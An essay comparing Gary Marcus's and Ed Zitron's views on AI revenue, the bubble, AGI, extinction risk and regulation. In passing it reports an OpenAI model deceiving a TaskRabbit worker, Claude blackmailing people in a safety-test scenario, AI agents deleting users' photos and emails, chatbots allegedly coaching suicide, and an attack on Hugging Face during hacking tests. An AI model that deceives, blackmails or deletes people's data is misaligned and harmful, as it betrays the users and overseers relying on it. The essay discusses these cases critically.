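In August 2025, just after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, both men estimated how large the AI market would be in the coming years. In Newport's *New Yorker* article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Zitron called it "a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market", and Marcus said fifty billion, "maybe a hundred".

Less than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached the top of Marcus's range. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month multiplied by twelve, so the two companies had not collected $100 billion in a year. But the count leaves out Google, Microsoft and everyone else who sells AI. Zitron's figure was clearly too low, and Marcus's "maybe a hundred" looks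 too low as well, unless revenue falls.

Zitron has since lowered his estimate. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, quotes him telling Vanity Fair that without the "insane financialization" LLMs are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry". He is guessing what would remain if investors stopped paying for everyone's AI, so no published revenue figure can confirm or refute this estimate, whereas events could prove his 2025 estimate wrong.

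### Forecasts of the crash

Zitron gave his clearest deadline in 2025, at a Seattle library event with the writer Cory Doctorow. According to GeekWire, Zitron said the bubble would burst "no later than Q3 2026". He had been warier that August in *AI Bubble 2027*, where he listed events instead of setting a date. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to die, a big technology company would have to stop spending on AI, and the data-centre company CoreWeave would fail. He wrote that going public would be "nigh-on impossible" for the two AI companies, and repeated a venture capitalist's calculation that funding would run out around February 2027.

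The third quarter of 2026 ended without a crash, and both AI companies survived it. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, and the largest cloud companies were still borrowing heavily in November. Zitron's prediction for that quarter failed by his own criteria, though the February date has not arrived yet.

Luu's audit of Zitron's predictions lists other failures. Zitron said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should be fired for it, but the app reached 750 million. He saw no realistic buyer for Cursor, which Luu says sold for $60 billion. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. The Cursor sale refutes his forecast but does not show that the company is profitable, since a buyer can overpay.

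Luu is contemptuous of Zitron, and he chose the predictions by asking ChatGPT for a list and then checking the originals, so they aren't a random sample. But he left out a popular accusation he thought unfair, that Zitron predicted OpenAI's collapse within two years. Zitron predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu gives him no credit for that, because almost any company losing billions has to do one or the other.

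One of Zitron's forecasts underestimated OpenAI's losses. *OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024*, a newsletter he wrote before the 2025 results, projected a loss of $14.4 billion for 2025, but the audited operating loss was $20.9 billion. He has been much better at predicting OpenAI's heavy losses than at predicting what would follow from them.

Piper objects to how Zitron responded when events went against him. In 2024, she writes, he quoted companies admitting that AI had added nothing to their revenue, and argued that investors would run out of patience unless the models improved a lot. She found this plausible at the time. Then the models improved and businesses started paying, and by 2026 he was alleging fraud on the scale of Enron. He wrote that he would bet OpenAI counted free usage as revenue, but conceded "I don't have proof".

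The audited accounts are strong evidence against that suspicion for 2025. He also doubted Anthropic's claims about its revenue, because his estimate of $3.6 billion for 2025 seemed suspiciously low beside them. Luu recounts that the journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet and found that it counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. Correcting these errors removed the discrepancy.

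Piper also noticed that two of his complaints undercut each other. He says the industry is building far too many data centres, and also that many of them aren't being built. If many aren't being built, overbuilding is less of a problem.

Zitron has answered only briefly in public. Heer reports that when Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions since 2024, Zitron said he had learned a lot in those two years. He had not become more cautious by January 2026, when he told Cool Zone Media listeners he had a "strong gut instinct" that the year would bring reckonings for the bubble.

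Marcus has made the same kind of mistake, if less often. In August 2024 he titled a newsletter post *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, and more than two years later the bubble has not collapsed. His seven predictions of March 2024 did better. He expected seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, no huge advance that year, price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust cure for hallucinations, modest corporate adoption and modest profits. Most of that describes 2024 well, though the profits prediction was, if anything, too optimistic about OpenAI. The adoption prediction has aged worst, since about 30% of Fortune 500 companies now have contracts with a leading AI start-up, according to The Argument.

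### Revenue, profit and valuation

The $100 billion is good evidence that customers want the product, but it doesn't make the present spending sensible, because selling the product may never earn back what it cost to develop. Piper thinks a serious bear case would start with that risk. She cites Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 made money, but not enough to cover its development before OpenAI replaced it. If competition keeps forcing replacements that quickly, the company could lose money even if every model sells well.

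OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, according to a September 2026 Financial Times report cited by the research firm Sacra. The most any company had previously burned before turning a profit was Uber's $31.5 billion, according to Obsolete.

Making a profit would not necessarily justify OpenAI's share price either. In October 2025 its nonprofit foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, which values the company at $500 billion, or 38 times that year's revenue. An investor who pays 20 times annual profit for a mature company would need OpenAI to make a profit of $25 billion a year to justify that price, nearly double its 2025 revenue.

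Rising valuations have also increased other companies' reported profits. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a calculation by Baolian Wang that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, largely paper gains on investments that are hard to sell. He estimates that these gains inflated the S&P 500's total earnings for the quarter by 12%.

Concern about the debt now extends well beyond Zitron's readers. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said share prices depended on AI delivering the expected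 profits. The Bank's warning is close to the last step in Zitron's argument, and it doesn't depend on inference losing money. Even Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), whose writer disagrees with Zitron on most questions about AI, called a crash highly likely.

The AI business could crash even if its products were valuable. Piper compares it to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors were right about the internet but still lost their money on companies such as Pets.com. Luu adds that if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, the models they had already built would still bring considerable change, and the failures would mostly affect who got rich.

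## Where they part: general intelligence, AI risk and regulation

Marcus and Zitron disagree much more about how dangerous AI is than about whether it pays. In September 2026 they both responded to the same warning. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

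Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings*, found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies disconcerting and plausible, but thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon and neglected the harm it does now. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, was far harsher. He wrote that Coxon did not really care about the actual harms of AI, and that the supposedly uncontrollable entities were "poorly-programmed cloud software".

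### Marcus on AGI and extinction

Marcus objects to the industry's approach to AGI and its timetable, but not to the goal itself. In The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), he said there was "definitely a chance" that kinds of AI not yet invented could help with science, medicine and elderly care.

Marcus worries about AI now, even without AGI, because a system that makes things up becomes dangerous once companies release it widely and people trust it. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful medical advice once in every 10,000 answers. If people asked it a hundred million medical questions a week, it would give 10,000 harmful answers a week. Marcus told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist in May 2023 that people would take the wrong medicine because of such errors, and that some would die. He also expected a flood of fake scientific articles, and criminals using deepfakes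 to extort money from families. He worried too about AutoGPT, an early system in which one bot had another write code, though neither understood security.

Marcus treats extinction as a separate matter. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Two months later, Terra Daily reported, he did not sign a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman did sign it, and Marcus thought it fair to ask why people like Altman were working on AI at all if they really believed this.

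In May 2025 Marcus debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, a member of the campaign group PauseAI, about "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) framed the choice as roughly 50% or less than 1%. Marcus almost certainly defended the lower figure, given his other statements and the fact that Shapira's show exists to warn of imminent extinction.

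Marcus (2026) set out his reasons in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, after CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon. He wrote that machines are not trying to take over the world and will not be any time soon. They are also not superintelligent (far more capable than people), though he presumes they eventually will be. He argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need some way to kill every human, and said he has never seen anyone from the "Doomer" camp explain this step well. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt, but found its explanation of this step weak. He thinks such writers underrate people and know almost nothing about how wars work.

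This is a good argument against a date of 2030. It is weaker against the long-run risk, because Marcus himself expects superintelligence. Yudkowsky has often replied to this sort of objection by pointing out that a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. The analogy has limits, since a chess player starts with a full set of pieces and knows exactly what counts as winning, while a machine would have to acquire physical means that people control. But it shows that the lack of a convincing story is only modest evidence of safety.

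Existential risk also usually covers outcomes as permanent as extinction, such as people losing control of their future for good. A machine could cause that without killing everyone, so Marcus's objection about the last survivors doesn't apply to it. The objection also doesn't apply to a disaster that kills a great many people if the rest recover. He does worry about something nearer, the concentration of power in the AI companies, which he calls highly dangerous in itself.

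### Zitron on AGI as an excuse

Zitron told the Newcomer Podcast in June 2026 that companies talk about AGI "because the current stuff isn't good enough". He was especially angry with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and called it disgraceful that Hassabis had repeatedly told audiences AGI is about ten years away.

The argument is strongest as a point about accounting. A company that loses money on its existing products can ask investors to judge it instead by something much more valuable that it hopes to build. AGI is ideal for this because nobody agrees on what would count as AGI, and the company can renew a ten-year forecast every year. Investors who accept the promise have little reason to treat any particular loss as a failure.

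None of that makes AGI impossible, and Zitron's explanation of why people talk about it fits Hassabis badly. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the stated aim of building general intelligence, long before the company had a chatbot to defend. The revenue figures also show that customers have been spending heavily on current products. Talk of AGI may well excuse OpenAI's losses while the company's executives sincerely expect to build it.

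Zitron sets a severe standard for machine intelligence. When his host, Eric Newcomer, asked what would change his mind, he said the companies would have to eliminate hallucinations completely. Newcomer objected that people make mistakes too. Zitron answered that people learn from their mistakes, whereas models can't learn. He added that he was only judging the companies by their own talk of replacing half of all white-collar workers.

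Zitron's remark about learning is a better argument than the demand for perfection. A model can use a correction while the correction is in front of it, but its internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, so the next user may meet the same mistake. A worker who remembered nothing from one week to the next would be hard to employ in many jobs. But this argument concerns what a general intelligence still needs, and Marcus could accept it and keep looking for one, while Zitron has shown little interest in that search. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) granted that LLMs are an interesting technology and useful for small, manageable pieces of work. He imagined what they might do in another year and answered, "the same thing, I guess?"

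### Warnings as advertising

Many critics besides Zitron think companies profit from frightening people. Serazio (2026) argued this to Fortune's business readers in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued it to Jacobin's socialist readers. There, Richard Seymour argued that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth a huge share of society's resources, and that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing.

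Zitron gives more detail about how the publicity works. He told Newcomer about a 2023 story in which an OpenAI model deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. By his account, the evaluators had prompted the model and picked among its responses, but newspapers reported that it had tricked someone by itself. He thinks Anthropic's stories about Claude blackmailing people work the same way. Newcomer replied that safety tests are meant to show whether a model can be made to do damage. Newcomer is right about the tests, but Zitron's complaint about the headlines is fair. It is useful to know that a model will blackmail someone in a scenario built to tempt it, but readers who never hear about the scenario will misunderstand the finding.

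Marcus agrees with much of this. He wrote in September that whenever Doomers warn of extinction, "VCs toss in billions more", and that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He listed the pause letter, which he had signed, among the Doomers' publicity successes. But he took Hubinger's post and similar remarks by OpenAI's chief scientist as good reason to think that at least some companies believe what they say. Zitron calls the industry a con, which implies that its leaders know its claims are false, while Marcus makes the arguably worse accusation that they are continuing work they believe could be catastrophic.

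A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the company issuing it stands to gain, but that gain doesn't make the warning false. Suppose a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if its product were dangerous, and 60% of the time if it were safe, because the publicity is good either way. The warning should then multiply the odds of danger by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). If the company would warn about a safe product only 10% of the time, because warnings cost it sales, the warning should multiply the odds by nine. Zitron's argument is a reason to lower the multiplier from nine towards 1.5, but not to go below 1, which would mean treating a warning as evidence of safety.

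The views of people with nothing to sell are therefore better evidence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed.

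Alexander's evidence refutes the idea that the companies invented the fear to sell chatbots, but it does much less to show whether the fear is correct. The early warnings show that the people who gave them were sincere, and people who thought AI would be immensely powerful were always the most likely to found companies to build it. The survey question combined extinction with other disasters, and researchers who are good at building models may be poor at forecasting what societies do with them. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall questioned where such probabilities come from and agreed with Marcus that most insiders know little about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe starting. But Marshall was also uneasy about critics on the left who had dismissed Coxon by reflex, since doing so suited what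 they already believed.

Claims about hacking are easier to check than claims about extinction. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. This cost it some sales, but calling a product too dangerous to release is also good publicity, and two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards. The decision alone doesn't reveal the motive. But outsiders can test whether a model breaks into computers, whatever its maker hoped to gain. Such a test would not settle the argument about extinction, because breaking into a network is very far from killing every human being, the step Marcus says is missing.

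### Harm without superintelligence

Zitron takes present harms seriously, and his list overlaps with Marcus's. He complained that Coxon never mentioned the people ChatGPT had allegedly coached towards suicide or murder-suicide, or the mass shootings in Florida and Canada in which he says it played a part. He is too quick to write that the chatbot "directly caused" the murder-suicide, because a record of a conversation can hardly show what the person would have done without the chatbot. In the manifesto he warned against giving a "mindless software tool" access to a computer's files, and linked to reports of AI agents deleting family photographs and a security researcher's emails.

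Other harms on his list do not depend on what the models can do. Gas turbines that power data centres pollute nearby Black neighbourhoods, and companies have trained models on other people's work without permission. He also expects ordinary people to pay for the industry's bad debts through their pension funds and insurance premiums.

His best argument on this subject came from an exchange about jobs. Newcomer said that AI would have to work before it could be bad for labour, and Zitron replied, "It just needs to be an excuse." An executive who believes the sales pitch can dismiss a department before finding out that the software can't replace it. The harm comes from the overselling, so a critic who thinks the models are weak has more reason to worry about it. Marcus's medical example is similar, with patients in place of executives.

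Both men, then, agree that unreliable AI can do grave harm, but they differ over what to call it. Zitron thinks that describing models as unstoppable beings with plans lets the people who run them escape responsibility. He made this argument about an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which happened while OpenAI was testing new models on 869 hacking exercises. Coxon and others spoke of AI acting of its own accord, whereas Zitron wanted to know what OpenAI had been trying to do. That is the right question after any industrial accident. But OpenAI can be fully responsible for what its software does and still be unable to predict it, and that inability is much of what people like Coxon mean by a loss of control.

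Zitron's account is weakest on harm that AI causes because it is capable. He wrote in September that AI "can't really do the things" Coxon was talking about. Some of those things remain speculative, such as a model making ten thousand copies of itself. But the attack on Hugging Face happened, and Zitron treats it as the one tangible thing Coxon discussed. Holding OpenAI responsible for the attack doesn't make the software less capable.

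Unreliability gives little protection against misuse. An accountant can't use software that gets the books right one time in ten, because somebody has to find the nine failures, but a criminal trying to break into networks can keep going until an attempt works. If each attempt cost $200 and one in ten worked, each success would cost about $2,000, which many criminals could afford. Marcus's emphasis on misuse allows for this better than Zitron's argument does, though Marcus too has usually said the danger comes from systems that are not good enough.

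### What governments should do

Marcus has asked for laws aimed at AI specifically. In May 2023 he testified beside Altman before a Senate subcommittee and proposed a safety review before any wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. He also wanted an agency to monitor systems after release, with the power to recall them, and he wanted more public money for research into safer kinds of AI. *Taming Silicon Valley* added proposals for rights over data, more transparency, legal liability for the companies and international governance.

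Some critics of the industry think belief in superintelligence corrupts this whole programme. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* disagrees with Marcus on this point, calling superintelligence a myth that pushes regulation in a direction the industry likes. It argues that Altman promoted the idea so hard for this reason once politicians began discussing rules. Altman did ask for a licensing agency at the same Senate hearing, and a costly licence suits a company that can afford one. Even if Alexander is right that no plot exists, rules written with the largest companies' help could still favour them.

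The case for Marcus's review does not depend on superintelligence, however. Medicines need approval because millions of people will take them, and he argues that a chatbot millions consult about their health needs review for the same reason. The review could favour large companies, but lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the review only to products with very many users, or to models with plainly dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

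Zitron's clearest request to governments in the Newcomer interview was that regulators not let OpenAI or Anthropic go public because, in his view, both are irresponsibly run and sell their products on what those products might do one day. After Anthropic's forecast of a profitable quarter leaked, he also asked whether the country still had a Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. He said the forecast relied on two months of discounted computing from Elon Musk.

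A ban on listing would keep small investors from buying the shares directly, but it would do less to protect the pension funds and insurers that Zitron worries about, since they can lose money on data-centre debt without owning any shares. It could also work against the wish he expresses in the same conversation to see proper accounts at last. A company has to disclose its finances when it files to go public, but if it stays private they can remain secret unless somebody leaks them. Regulators could demand the accounts and then refuse the listing, but a company that expected a refusal would have little reason to file.

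Zitron's proposal doesn't conflict with Marcus's, because a securities regulator would examine matters such as who holds Oracle's debt, while a safety agency would examine whether a model can break into a hospital's network. Zitron could support pre-release reviews without believing any claims about AGI, since bad medical advice and deleted files are among his own complaints. Marcus, who thinks the bubble will burst, has good reason to want honest accounts. The choice between the proposals matters mainly if politicians will pass only one kind of law. In that case Marcus's is stronger, because a company with honest books could still sell a model that gives deadly medical advice or helps criminals break into networks.
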